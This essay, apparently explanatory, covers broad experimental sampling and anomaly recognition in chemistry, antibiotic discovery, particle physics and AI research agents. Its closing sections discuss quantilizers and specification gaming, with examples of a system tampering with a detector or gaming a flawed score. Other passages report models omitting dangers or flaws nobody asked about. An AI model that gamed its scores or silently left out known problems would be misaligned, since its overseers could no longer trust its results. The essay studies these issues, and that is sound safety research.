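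In *Accelerated Serendipity*, McNally, Prier and MacMillan (2011) chose molecules with common chemical groups that were not expected to react with one another, because known reactions would clutter the results. A robot mixed every possible pair. A pool of 19 molecules makes 171 pairs, and the robot tested these with one set of catalysts after another. One person could run about 1,000 reactions a day this way.

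An instrument first separated each mixture and measured the mass of the molecules in it. A strong signal at a high mass suggested that the two starting molecules had joined, and software compared the signal with a library of known compounds to guess the structure. The chemists then judged whether the reaction was unexpected and whether it might be useful.

They began with metal catalysts such as gold, iron and ruthenium. In up to 3,500 reactions, they found new catalysts for three known types of reaction, but nothing unexpected. They then moved to photoredox catalysis, a young field in which a catalyst absorbs light and passes an electron to another molecule. MacMillan reasoned that a little-explored area was more likely to hold something unknown than one chemists had studied for 50 years.

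The robot found a new reaction within 1,000 photoredox reactions run under a household lamp. An amine had joined to a ring of carbon atoms at a position where it doesn't normally react. The product belongs to a family found in eight of the 100 best-selling drugs. Stephen Buchwald, a chemist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who was not involved in the work, said nobody could honestly claim to have predicted the reaction.

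At first only 11% of the starting material turned into the product, so a screen that kept only reactions with good yields would have discarded this one. Development was then planned, as it was for penicillin. The group changed the solvent, the base and the catalyst, raised the yield to 85%, and reported 32 examples, including one that modified the antibiotic linezolid. They also proposed a mechanism in which the catalyst gives an electron to the ring and takes one from the amine, the amine then loses a hydrogen, and the two fragments join. MacMillan said that once they had a mechanism, they could design other new reactions deliberately.

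Princeton University says the group made the discovery in a single day of trials, which is fair for the photoredox work but leaves out the reactions with metals. Across both sets of reactions, the method produced one valuable surprise in up to 4,500 reactions. MacMillan says the group found many other new reactions, though new ones are not always interesting or important.

The search was only partly random. The robot tried every pair without favouring any, but the chemists had used their judgement to pick the field, choose the molecules and exclude known reactions. Robbins and Hartwig (2011), in *A Simple, Multidimensional Approach to High-Throughput Discovery of Catalytic Reactions*, described another large-scale search in the same year, so more than one group had the idea.

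Lowe reports in *It takes more than random stumbling to find new reactions* that engineered serendipity feels like cheating to some people, as if new reactions ought to come from talent and intellect. He replies that chemists found many of the most useful reactions by accident while working on something else.

### Searching the soil for antibiotics

The largest trial of broad sampling began in 1939, when Selman Waksman, a soil microbiologist at Rutgers University in New Jersey, started a systematic search for soil microbes that kill other microbes. His students spread soil on plates, picked out single colonies and tested whether each one stopped nearby bacteria from growing. They concentrated on actinomycetes, bacteria that grow in threads like a mould.

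Waksman's students were deliberately looking for the clear zone that Fleming had seen around a colony. Their discoveries were therefore planned, although nobody could predict which soil sample would contain a useful microbe. The group found actinomycin in 1940 and streptothricin in 1942, but both were too poisonous to use as general antibiotics. In 1943 Albert Schatz, one of the students, isolated streptomycin, the first antibiotic that worked against tuberculosis.

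Drug companies copied the method, and within about ten years it had led to chloramphenicol, the tetracyclines, erythromycin and vancomycin. But by the 1960s, most of the active microbes they found made antibiotics that chemists already knew.

Some antibiotics are far more common in soil than others. The microbiologist Richard Baltz has estimated that roughly one soil actinomycete in ten makes streptothricin, one in 100 makes streptomycin and one in ten million makes daptomycin, which was discovered much later. At those rates, a company that screened ten million strains would expect to find daptomycin once, along with a million strains that make streptothricin and 100,000 that make streptomycin. If identifying each of those took an hour, the company would spend about 550 person-years on known antibiotics.

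A simple model shows how quickly such a search slows down. Suppose there are seven kinds of antibiotic, occurring in one strain in 10, one in 100, and so on down to one in ten million. The expected number of kinds found is 1.7 after screening 100 strains, 2.7 after 1,000 and 3.7 after 10,000, so each new kind takes about ten times as many strains to find as the one before.

Exhaustion only partly explains the decline. Many companies stopped looking partly because antibiotics earn less than drugs that people take for years. But companies that changed what they sampled didn't always do better. David Payne and colleagues at GlaxoSmithKline reported in 2007 that the company had run 70 screens for new antibacterial drugs between 1995 and 2001. Each screen tested hundreds of thousands of compounds, mostly synthetic, and together they produced only five promising leads. The tests were cheap and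 numerous, but the collection apparently contained few compounds that could get into bacteria and kill them.

A new way of growing microbes was more successful. Most soil bacteria don't grow on laboratory plates, so Waksman's method couldn't test them. Losee Ling, Kim Lewis and colleagues grew some of these bacteria in a device buried in soil, which let nutrients reach the cells. They tested extracts from about 10,000 strains, still looking for a clear zone on a plate of bacteria, and in 2015 reported teixobactin, which belonged to a new class of antibiotics.

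### When breadth works

These programmes differed most in how common finds were.

| Programme | Cost of a trial | Readout | How common were finds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haverford crystals | A day's heating, in batches | Crystal size | 41 in 110 test reactions |
| Princeton reactions | About 1,000 a day for one person | Mass of any new product | One valuable surprise in up to 4,500 |
| Early soil screening | One colony on a plate | Clear zone | Streptomycin in one strain in 100 |
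| Late soil screening | The same | The same | Daptomycin in one strain in ten million |

A rough formula combines the costs and the chances:

cost per find = (cost of a trial + chance of a flag × cost of checking it) ÷ (density of finds × chance of catching one)

Suppose a trial costs $5, the recognizer flags one result in 100, and checking a flagged result costs $500. Each trial then costs $10 on average, half of it for checking. If one trial in 1,000 produces a discovery and the recognizer catches half of those discoveries, each one caught costs $20,000. If only one trial in a million produces a discovery, the cost is $20 million. Even if robots made the trials free, these costs would only halve unless checking also became cheaper.

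What an experiment measures limits which surprises a laboratory can detect. At Haverford, a crystal with extraordinary magnetic properties would have received the same top score as any other large crystal. The Princeton instrument could detect products nobody had imagined, but only if they could be vaporised without breaking down. A plate of bacteria reveals only what kills the bacteria or stops their growth. Varying the experiments more widely does little good if the instrument records only the expected kind of success.

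Density is the hardest of these quantities to know in advance, but a laboratory can estimate it from its own results. If 1,000 trials contain no finds, the true rate is probably below three in 1,000. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out that the chance of the next hit being new is roughly the share of hits so far that have appeared exactly once. If a screen has produced 200 active strains and ten of them make an antibiotic that no other strain in the screen makes, the next hit has about a 5% chance of making one that is new to that screen. A falling share is a reason to sample somewhere else, as the Princeton chemists did when they switched from metals to light.

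## Machines that look for the unexpected

A thought experiment from 2026 shows how an automated laboratory could throw away a discovery like penicillin. Robots put small rings of DNA, called plasmids, into bacteria to make them produce a useful chemical. They measure how much of the chemical each design yields, and a program uses the results to choose the next designs. One plasmid happens to code for a powerful new antibiotic. The antibiotic kills the bacteria carrying the plasmid, so the yield is 0%, and the program drops the design along with the others that failed.

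The score doesn't reveal the antibiotic because many ordinary faults, such as the plasmid failing to enter the bacteria, also give a yield of zero. If the laboratory also recorded how many bacteria were alive in each dish, a dead culture would stand out from healthy ones that made none of the chemical. Someone would still have to rule out a malfunction by repeating the experiment and then testing whether the liquid kills fresh bacteria.

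The program also learns to avoid similar designs, so the laboratory makes fewer and fewer of the plasmids that could reveal the antibiotic. This is worse than overlooking the result, because when Fleming's colleagues ignored his plate, the mould didn't become any rarer in the building.

One remedy is to have the program predict each result and investigate when a prediction is badly wrong, whatever the yield. But this works only for things the laboratory measures. If a plasmid made the bacteria glow at a wavelength that none of the cameras could detect, the data would contain no sign of it. Astronomers similarly missed pulsars because their receivers averaged away the pulses.

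### Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, a ring near Geneva, have built programs that flag unusual results. Bunches of protons cross in the collider 40 million times a second, and CMS, one of its two large general-purpose detectors, cannot store all the data. An electronic filter called the level-1 trigger has a few microseconds to select which events to keep. Physicists wrote most of its rules to catch events they expected to be interesting, so it could permanently discard the evidence of a new particle.

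*Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) describes two programs that CMS added to the trigger to keep unusual events. Both use autoencoders, the kind of network that served as a theory in Dubova's simulation. Physicists train them on collisions recorded without any selection, so the networks learn to compress and rebuild ordinary events well but tend to rebuild unusual ones badly.

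One of the programs, AXOL1TL, examines particles that the trigger has identified. According to *Proceedings of "Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation" LHCP26, 20/05/2026* (2026), the version introduced in 2025 scores an event by adding the squared differences between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones. Suppose an ordinary event has the values 50, 30 and 20, and the network rebuilds it as 49, 31 and 20. The score is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. If the network rebuilds a stranger event of 50, 30 and 90 as 52, 33 and 40, the score is 4 + 9 + 2,500 = 2,513. The other program, CICADA, examines the raw pattern of energy in the detector, which contains details that are lost when the trigger sorts it into particles.

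In 2024 the two programs selected more than four billion events, almost all of them presumably ordinary. Even a filter that flagged only one in a million of the 40 million crossings each second would keep 400 million events in four months of continuous running. Known particles such as the Z boson stand out clearly in the selected events, which Vami takes as a sign that AXOL1TL picks out what a physicist would find interesting.

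*Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (2024) reports, however, that both programs tend to give higher anomaly scores to events with more particles. If a new particle produced events with only a few particles, those events might get low scores.

Nobody has announced a discovery from these events. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026) reports that physicists were still developing the first analyses of the 2024 data, and that ATLAS, the other large detector, was getting its first such trigger for 2026. So far the triggers have helped with occurrence, by making sure that strange events are recorded, but not with recognition.

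CMS has completed one search for anomalies in data collected from 2016 to 2018. The physicists looked for an unknown heavy particle that decays into two lighter ones, each producing a jet (a narrow spray of particles) with an unusual internal structure. They scored every event by five methods, kept the strangest 1% by each method, and checked whether the masses of those events clustered around one value.

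An autoencoder can give an event a high score merely because its mass is rare, so the physicists set a different threshold for each mass. Three of the other methods avoid defining "strange" directly. One trains a program to tell events in a narrow range of masses from events on either side. The two groups look the same unless there is a new particle in that range, in which case the program learns what makes the particle's events different.

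The largest excess was 2.9 standard deviations, which chance alone would produce about once in 500 tries at a single mass. The physicists looked at many masses with five methods, so an excess of this size isn't surprising, and particle physicists normally require five standard deviations to claim a discovery. In tests with simulated particles, all five methods were more sensitive than a search that ignored the structure of the jets, but less sensitive than one designed for the specific particle. A filter designed for jets with two cores did worse on jets with three than no filter.

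The physicists also tested whether this approach could find a real particle by applying it to data containing top quarks, without labelling which jets came from them. The program clearly separated those jets from the rest. By checking which measurements it had relied on, the physicists worked out that the unusual jets had a mass of about 173 GeV (a unit of mass in particle physics), three cores and a bottom quark inside, which are the known properties of the top quark. This is good evidence that people could make sense of a flagged anomaly. However, the physicists had chosen a mass range where they knew the top quark would be.

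### Adding a significance test

An anomaly score can rank events from ordinary to strange, but it doesn't measure how often chance would produce a set of events that strange. *AutoSciDACT* (Bright-Thonney, Reissel and colleagues, 2025) presents a program, meant for many sciences, that also estimates this frequency.

Their method first reduces hundreds or thousands of measurements to a handful of numbers. It does this with a network trained on labelled examples, often from simulations, to place examples of the same kind close together and examples of different kinds far apart. Another program then compares the new data with a larger reference set that contains only known things, and looks for the places where the two differ most. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the researchers run the same comparison on many data sets that contain nothing new. If only two in 1,000 of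 those differ from the reference set at least as much as the real data do, the probability of getting such a result by chance is about 0.002.

Bright-Thonney and colleagues tried this method on gravitational-wave recordings, simulated particle jets, images of tissue and pictures of butterfly wings. Each time, they left one kind of example out of the training data and added a few to the new data. They report that the method reliably detected these examples, sometimes when they made up less than 1% of the data. But the researchers knew what they had added, so these were tests of the method and not discoveries.

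A small probability also doesn't rule out an artefact, as OPERA's loose cable showed. If a detector is slightly out of calibration, its data will differ from the reference set, and the method will correctly detect the difference. The training data for gravitational waves included "glitches", short bursts of noise from the instrument, so the network could learn to recognize known faults. But a new kind of glitch would still look like a new phenomenon. Bright-Thonney and colleagues plan to deal with such errors in future work.

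### A program that searches for surprises

These detectors respond to strange data when it arrives, while AutoDiscovery, a system from the Allen Institute for AI and its partners, uses a language model to choose what to investigate. A person gives it a data set without a research question. The model proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it, reads the result and then proposes another.

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) chooses which hypotheses to follow using Bayesian surprise, which measures how far the data change a belief. The system prompts a language model several times to judge whether a hypothesis is true, then repeats this after giving it the test result. If *k* of the *n* answers before the test are yes, the estimated belief is (1 + *k*)/(2 + *n*). The system adds the later answers to the earlier ones to get the new estimate.

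Suppose the model says yes twice in ten before the test and ten times in ten afterwards. Its belief rises from 3/12, or 0.25, to 13/22, or 0.59. The full calculation also allows for uncertainty about these estimates by giving each possible belief θ a probability before and after:

surprise = ∫ p_after(θ) × ln[p_after(θ) / p_before(θ)] dθ

This is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. In the example it is about 3.2. Agarwal and colleagues count a result as a surprise only if the estimate also crosses 0.5, so a rise from 0.58 to 0.77 would not count.

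The system then searches for more surprises by building a tree, in which each hypothesis can lead to several new ones. It chooses where to continue by giving each branch a score:

branch score = share of surprises so far + bonus for having been tried rarely

The bonus is C√(2 ln *N* / *n*), where *N* is the number of visits to the point where the branches divide, *n* is the number of visits to this branch, and C sets how much the search favors less-visited branches. Suppose C is 1 and *N* is 100. A branch with 18 surprises in 60 visits scores 0.30 + 0.39 = 0.69, while one with a single surprise in five visits scores 0.20 + 1.36 = 1.56. The search tries the second branch next, even though its rate of surprises is lower, because five visits are too few to judge it by.

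Agarwal and colleagues tested the tree search on 21 data sets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses for each. They compared it with four alternatives: proposing hypotheses independently, following a single chain of them, always pursuing the best branch, and keeping only the best eight at each level. All the methods used the same language model, GPT-4o. The tree search found 5% to 29% more surprises than the others and did best on 17 of the 21 data sets.

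A hypothesis that is surprising to a language model may be common knowledge to a specialist, so the researchers also asked people with master's degrees or doctorates in science and technical subjects. These people found 67% of the hypotheses the system had labelled surprising to be so, and the figure was 62% among those who knew the subject well. When the system instead relied on the model's direct answers about whether a hypothesis was surprising, the figure was only 11%.

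However, searching for surprise did not produce more useful findings. People rated 79% of the findings useful when the search followed Bayesian surprise, and between 78% and 80% when it followed one of three simpler scores. The ratings for interest were just as close. Bayesian surprise matches human surprise quite well, but it is much less clear that it leads to findings worth pursuing.

A search for surprising results also tends to turn up errors. If someone tests 500 false hypotheses and accepts any result that had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, about 25 of the hypotheses will look true, and those are likely to be surprising. Two people checked 175 of the experiments and found that about 98% were valid and correctly programmed, which rules out many mistakes but not flukes. Testing for flukes would require a separate data set.

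The surprises were more often expected effects that failed to appear than unexpected effects. The famous cases mostly involve unexpected effects, such as the glow of Röntgen's screen. AutoDiscovery also checks only whether each hypothesis is true, so if a test gives the expected answer, the surprise score stays at zero even when something else in the data is odd.

### Checking every observation against the literature

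SciLink, a system for analysing materials, is meant to catch observations unrelated to the original question. Yao, Samantray and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Serendipity*, describe how it turns microscope images and spectra into separate claims, such as that a crystal contains a certain defect. It then uses a program that searches the scientific literature to check whether each claim has been reported before, and scores the claim for novelty. A 1 is textbook knowledge, a 3 resembles published work without being identical, and a 5 would challenge established theory. For claims that seem new, it prepares a computer simulation to help explain them and can suggest another experiment.

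Yao and colleagues tried the system on examples including an image of molybdenum disulphide, a material that can form sheets a few atoms thick. They say the examples are meant to show how it works, not to report new discoveries.

A program that looked up every unexplained number might have connected Penzias and Wilson's excess noise with McKellar's temperature and with Alpher and Herman's prediction. It could also have been misled, as Doroshkevich and Novikov were by Ohm's paper.

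A high novelty score is weak evidence of a discovery, because artefacts are often novel too. SciLink would need to combine its literature search with checks like those Röntgen and the Parkes astronomers made.

Other systems work towards a goal that someone sets. *Kosmos* (2025) describes one that spends up to 12 hours on a data set, reading about 1,500 papers and running 42,000 lines of code. Its developers list seven discoveries. Three matched results in manuscripts the system had not seen, and the developers say the other four were new. This is evidence that such a system can find things in data, but a finding that serves the stated objective is not serendipitous in Walpole's sense.

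### Five invented worlds

A language model that seems to make a discovery may be repeating something from its training data. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) avoids this by using invented worlds with their own laws, which their system, Albert, has to work out by experiment. Rowstron and Chadha work at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government.

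The five worlds cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect, and each has about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth. Albert gets three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours. It divides the work into roles, all played by the same language model. One explores, one proposes hypotheses, one chooses which to test, one carries out the experiment, and one summarizes the records when they become too long.

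| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | All rules but one | All rules |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | No more than 3 of 5 in each | No more than 3 of 5 in each |

GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of the 25 rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash at most 16, assuming each world has exactly five. This is evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat what they have read, because Rowstron and Chadha kept the rules secret and made them unlike real science. Both models did far better than models from a year earlier.

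The scoring is generous in two ways. Each model had three attempts at each world, and only the best one counted. A model with a 50% chance of solving a world on each attempt would have an 88% chance of solving it at least once in three. False rules also carried no penalty, so a model that reported three real rules and two invented ones did as well as a model that reported only the three real ones. This matters in a laboratory, where someone would have to check all five.

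Albert also knows that there are rules to find, whereas Fleming did not know there was anything to find on his plate. The test is a good measure of designing experiments and revising hypotheses, but a weaker measure of noticing something nobody asked for. Rowstron and Chadha have reported results only for GPT and Gemini models, and stronger models have come out since. A newer set of games, DiG-bench, hides the goal as well as the rules, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 469*, but the players still know that they are in a game.

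### Do language models notice what nobody asked about?

The gorilla that Yanai and Lercher hid in their data is an easy test for a language model. Gohel (2025), in *Your AI can't see gorillas*, gave ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the data along with the instructions given to students who had no hypotheses. Both models drew the scatter plot that shows the gorilla, then discussed averages and correlations without mentioning it.

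When Gohel uploaded the plot as a picture, ChatGPT said that the points seemed to form an artistic pattern, and Claude said that the data looked artificial. Neither recognized the gorilla, but Claude's answer was more useful to a scientist because correlations in artificial data are meaningless. Each model was tried only once, informally, and both models are now old.

Larger tests suggest that expectations were part of the problem. Couch (2025), in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, secretly altered well-known data sets and asked models to plot them. In one about cars, fuel economy no longer fell as horsepower rose, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both described it as falling. The models could read plots well enough, since three models described between 87% and 100% of them correctly when Posit, the software company behind the test, gave them only the picture, without having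 them write the code for it. The mistake resembles that of Bruner and Postman's students, who took a black three of hearts for a three of spades.

Couch and Altman (2026) report in *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* that the best score on the altered data rose from 9% for a model released in March 2025 to 33% in December and 73% in June 2026. They expect people who work with data to score close to 100%. Some of the improvement may come from training data that describes the test, which has been public since 2025.

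Posit (2026) then made a harder version that is closer to ordinary work. After a few routine requests, the user asks for a plot that shows a subtle flaw in the data, such as a sensor stuck at one value or a few points that lie exactly on a line because someone filled in missing data with a formula. A model gets a full point for mentioning the flaw unprompted and half a point for mentioning it only when asked what it sees.

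The best score was 16%, for Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Models usually mentioned the flaw when it was more obvious, so Posit thinks they mostly fail to notice it, rather than noticing it and leaving it out of their answers. Models were also much less likely to notice a flaw when they added a fitted line to the plot, which they sometimes did without being asked. Posit says only an attentive analyst would do well on the test, but has not published a human score for comparison.

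AI models given a narrow task leave things out, as people do. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 short descriptions of chest scans, each including a nodule and something more dangerous, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Four models mentioned the danger almost every time when asked to report everything important, but much less often when asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule.

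| Model | Mentioned the danger while assessing the nodule | Mentioned the star while counting ribs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 50% |

When asked to describe everything, including anything unexpected, the models reported the star between 79% and 96% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair, because that wording tells the model to look for oddities. A model may also have detected the star and omitted it as irrelevant to the question, but the user still doesn't learn about it.

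Shin proposes having a second model review each case without a narrow task. In a trial of 24 descriptions, the second model identified every danger that the first had left out. The trial was small, and a collapsed lung is a danger that appears in every medical textbook. Still, running a laboratory's data through a second program without giving it a hypothesis is much easier than finding a second team of scientists with time to spare.

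The same weakness appears when models work on longer tasks. *BlindToChange* (2026) finds that leading models nearly always discover a recent change in the world when someone asks about it, but often miss it when nobody mentions it, even though their answer depends on it. In *AgentPerturb* (2026), researchers altered the information given to DeepSeek-V4-Flash and examined 30 runs, across 13 tasks, that failed with the altered information but succeeded without it. In 27 of them, the model never remarked that anything might be wrong.

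*Agon* (2026) gives an example from automated research in which a program was training a robot to handle an object. The robot never touched it in 1,280 attempts, but every attempt was recorded as a normal completion, and the system did not detect the problem.

Cui (2026), in *InquiTree*, tested whether models catch false results in the middle of a study. He turned 30 neuroscience papers into a game in which the model chooses a topic, designs an experiment and receives the result. Some results were plausible but false, and Cui counted a success when the model immediately asked to repeat the experiment. When he showed models the false results outside the game and asked if the results were valid, many were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Some did worse than that during the game.

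Cui concludes that long tasks worsen a model's judgement, but the two figures are hard to compare because guessing whether a statement is valid gives the right answer half the time, while repeating one experiment in ten at random catches only 10% of false results. Repeating so few may still be sensible if experiments are expensive. The models also date from 2025. Still, a plausible false result can't be detected by reading it, so a system needs to repeat some experiments even when nothing looks wrong.

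### Do machines lack something that discovery needs?

Some critics think better models won't solve the problem. *What Gets Lost When Science Is Optimised*, an opinion article on a Springer Nature website, argues that automated systems search within a space people have defined in advance. The most important surprises show that something is missing from that space, and a larger model will only search the same space more thoroughly. Automated laboratories also remove outliers and contamination, where such surprises have often first appeared. People, by contrast, can notice an oddity, leave it unexplained for years, and invent a new concept when the old ones fail.

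Human scientists rely on boredom, curiosity and untidy benches to make unexpected discoveries, but a discoverer need not have these, and a machine might get the same results by other means. A robot could deliberately vary the light on its plates, as Kelner and Dulbecco did through carelessness. A program could search every chart at once, where Bell had to remember a bit of scruff she had seen weeks earlier.

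The argument about a missing dimension is strongest when it concerns instruments. No amount of computing would help the plasmid laboratory find a glow that its cameras can't record. But people have the same limit, and the usual solution for both is a new instrument.

The article also says that machines do not register surprise unless someone programs in a measure of it. That is roughly right about the plasmid laboratory, but AutoDiscovery shows that people can build one, and its measure agrees with human surprise about two-thirds of the time. Nobody has yet written a measure of which surprises are worth pursuing. People may not be reliable judges of this either, since Farman doubted the ozone hole and Blondlot believed in N-rays.

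Inventing new concepts matters less for recognizing anomalies than the critics suggest. Röntgen had the wrong theory of X-rays, and Penzias and Wilson had no theory of their excess noise. All three had detailed expectations, saw that something did not fit, and ruled out the ordinary explanations. Language models have read more about what to expect than any person could. In the tests, their main weakness comes at an earlier step, when they often fail to examine a result that nobody has asked about. Their rapid improvement on obvious oddities suggests that this limit is not permanent, but their 16% score on subtle ones shows that it is still serious.

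No test described here settles the dispute, because in each someone had hidden the answer or already knew it. A fairer test would train a model only on text written before 1965, then give it a large set of engineering reports from the time, including Ohm's. Most of the other unexplained readings in those reports would come from bad joints and calibration errors. The test would show whether the model picked out Ohm's 3.3 K, and how many readings caused by these faults it picked out as well.

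## Whether broad sampling and good recognition could replace strong optimization

Röntgen, Fleming and Fahlberg got remarkable results from ordinary actions. A laboratory might therefore make breakthroughs without strong optimization by running a huge number of ordinary experiments, using a good recognizer to pick out the anomalies, and developing the best ones through routine work.

This plan would work only if ordinary research produces the anomalies, a recognizer can find them without becoming a strong optimizer itself, ordinary steps are enough to develop them, and the laboratory can wait. The claim that the plan would be safer is based on the mathematics of quantilizers.

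### How a quantilizer limits harm

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer while a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a system that is told to make money on the stock market and might cause a crash because its goal doesn't mention crashes.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's definition. Let D(*a*) be the probability that a trusted source would choose action *a*, and let U(*a*) be the score the system predicts for that action. Rank the actions by U and keep the best ones until their probabilities add up to *q*. The quantilizer picks among these in proportion to how often the trusted source would choose them:

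Q(*a*) = D(*a*)/*q* for actions in the top fraction *q*, and 0 for all others

If the cut-off falls partway through an action's probability, that action gets only the remaining probability. With *q* = 1, the quantilizer copies the trusted source. As *q* shrinks towards zero, it comes closer to always taking the best-scoring action the source might choose.

In this invented example, a chemist wants a higher reading on a detector:

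| Action | Predicted score | Trusted chemists | 0.1-quantilizer | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper with the detector | 100 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Try a new catalyst | 60 | 4.99% | 49.9% | 0% |
| Raise the temperature | 50 | 5% | 50% | 0% |
| Everything else | Below 50 | 90% | 0% | 0% |

The quantilizer is ten times as likely to tamper as a trusted chemist, but it still does so only once in 1,000 experiments.

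The same reasoning gives a general limit on harm. Let C(*a*) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning any harm that the score leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, so:

expected cost = Σ Q(*a*) C(*a*) ≤ Σ [D(*a*)/*q*] C(*a*) = (1/*q*) × expected cost under D

If trusted chemists cause $20 of hidden damage per experiment on average, a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most $200 on average and a 0.01-quantilizer at most $2,000. This holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee. A strategy that chooses some action more than 1/*q* times as often as the trusted source does would exceed the limit if all the hidden harm came from that action.

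The guarantee can fail when hidden effects may be very good as well as very bad. Suppose 1% of ordinary experiments have an unexpected benefit worth $1 million and another 1% do $1 million of unexpected harm. The average hidden effect is zero, but a 0.01-quantilizer might choose only the harmful experiments. Carey shows that if hidden effects are unlimited in both directions, only copying the trusted source has any guarantee.

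A laboratory that relies on serendipity is hoping for large hidden benefits, so it should count harms separately. In this example the average harm is $10,000 per experiment, so the expected harm from a 0.01-quantilizer is at most $1 million, the cost of the unlucky choice.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forwards but scored points for leaning forwards, so a program trained to maximize the score made it lean over and fall. The quantilizers learned by copying only the best-scoring games that people had played. They did better than the maximizer at the real goal in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation only at hopping, when they copied the top 1%. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only case where the theoretical guarantee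 applied. The top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four, which may be too few to learn from.

### Why a quantilizer alone does not produce serendipity

A quantilizer ranks actions before anyone carries them out, so it can eliminate the chance of a lucky accident whose value appears only afterwards. No bacteriologist would have predicted a high score for leaving a plate where mould could land on it. A quantilizer that ranked plasmids by expected yield might never make the one that happened to code for an antibiotic.

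A quantilizer can't raise the chance of finding an anomaly very far either, because the bound that limits how much more likely it can make a harmful outcome applies equally to lucky ones. If one ordinary experiment in 100,000 leads to an anomaly, at most one in 10,000 of those chosen by a 0.1-quantilizer will. Even that rate would require a score that happened to favour the right experiments. Scoring experiments for unfamiliarity might help a little, but researchers can't rank them by anomalies they haven't thought of.

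Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, describes a practical way to build a quantilizer but doubts that it would be worth much. The method is to ask a language model what a good and capable person would do, draw many answers, and keep one of the best. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives about ten bits of optimization, because 1,000 is roughly 2¹⁰, and each further bit doubles the number of answers needed. Jermyn also argues that a more powerful quantilizer is more dangerous, because its actions are less like those of the trusted source. A reply to his post points out that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that search without such a model, not safer than the model itself.

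Broad sampling differs from strong optimization because researchers select among results instead of actions. Similarly, in natural selection, organisms with useful mutations leave more offspring without anyone predicting which mutations will be useful. Fleming didn't need to foresee what would happen on his culture plate, because he could look at it afterwards.

The disadvantage of broad sampling is that the laboratory must run all the experiments. If each does $20 of hidden damage on average, a million of them will do about $20 million. A quantilizer with *q* equal to one in a million has the same upper limit on expected harm for a single action, so broad sampling doesn't reduce that limit. Its advantage is that the harm usually comes as many small, familiar accidents, and the laboratory can stop if they get worse, whereas the quantilizer could do all its damage at once.

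Stopping early doesn't help when a single accident would be a disaster. If an ordinary experiment has a one in ten million chance of releasing a dangerous microbe, a million such experiments have almost a 10% chance of releasing one. A laboratory would need to exclude these experiments in advance, however ordinary they are.

### A million ordinary experiments

Suppose, for illustration, that each experiment has a chance *p* of one in 100,000 of producing a real anomaly. The recognizer flags a real anomaly with probability *r* = 0.5 and raises a false alarm on any other result with probability *f* = 0.01. After *N* = 1,000,000 experiments:

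recognized anomalies = *Npr* = 5

false alarms = *N*(1 − *p*)*f* ≈ 10,000

share of flags that are real = *pr* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*] ≈ 1 in 2,000

The laboratory has about a 99% chance of recognizing at least one anomaly. But if checking each flag takes one person a day, checking them all takes about 40 years of work, or eight years for each real anomaly.

This table changes one number at a time:

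| Change | Recognized anomalies | False alarms | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| The recognizer never misses (*r* = 1) | 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Ten times fewer false alarms (*f* = 0.001) | 5 | 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| A thousand times fewer (*f* = 0.00001) | 5 | 10 | 1 in 3 |
| Anomalies ten times as common (*p* = 0.0001) | 50 | 10,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Anomalies ten times as rare (*p* = 0.000001) | 0.5 | 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

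Catching every anomaly would only double the number of discoveries, because the recognizer already catches half. Reducing false alarms saves far more work, and making anomalies more common saves work and produces more discoveries. If anomalies are a tenth as common, the laboratory has only about a 39% chance of recognizing at least one.

In practice these numbers affect each other. A stricter recognizer might cut *f* to 0.001 but also cut *r* to 0.2, leaving two recognized anomalies instead of five. This could still be worthwhile if experiments are quick and checking is slow. With time for 10,000 checks, the laboratory could run ten million experiments and recognize about 20 anomalies.

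A second check can help even more. If it keeps 90% of the real anomalies and only 1% of the false alarms, the laboratory is left with 4.5 real anomalies and 100 false alarms, or about one real anomaly in every 23 flagged results. But the second check won't help this much if it shares the first one's faults, as it did at OPERA.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is already demanding, given that more than half of the results in Dunbar's laboratories contradicted predictions.

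### New tools and the base distribution

Researchers observed signs of X-rays and the microwave background before anyone recognized them, which supports the idea that ordinary research produces important anomalies. The main objection is that new tools, which *Predictable serendipity* linked to many unexpected discoveries, change what counts as ordinary research. Before Hewish built his array, a million more observations with slow receivers would probably not have revealed pulsars.

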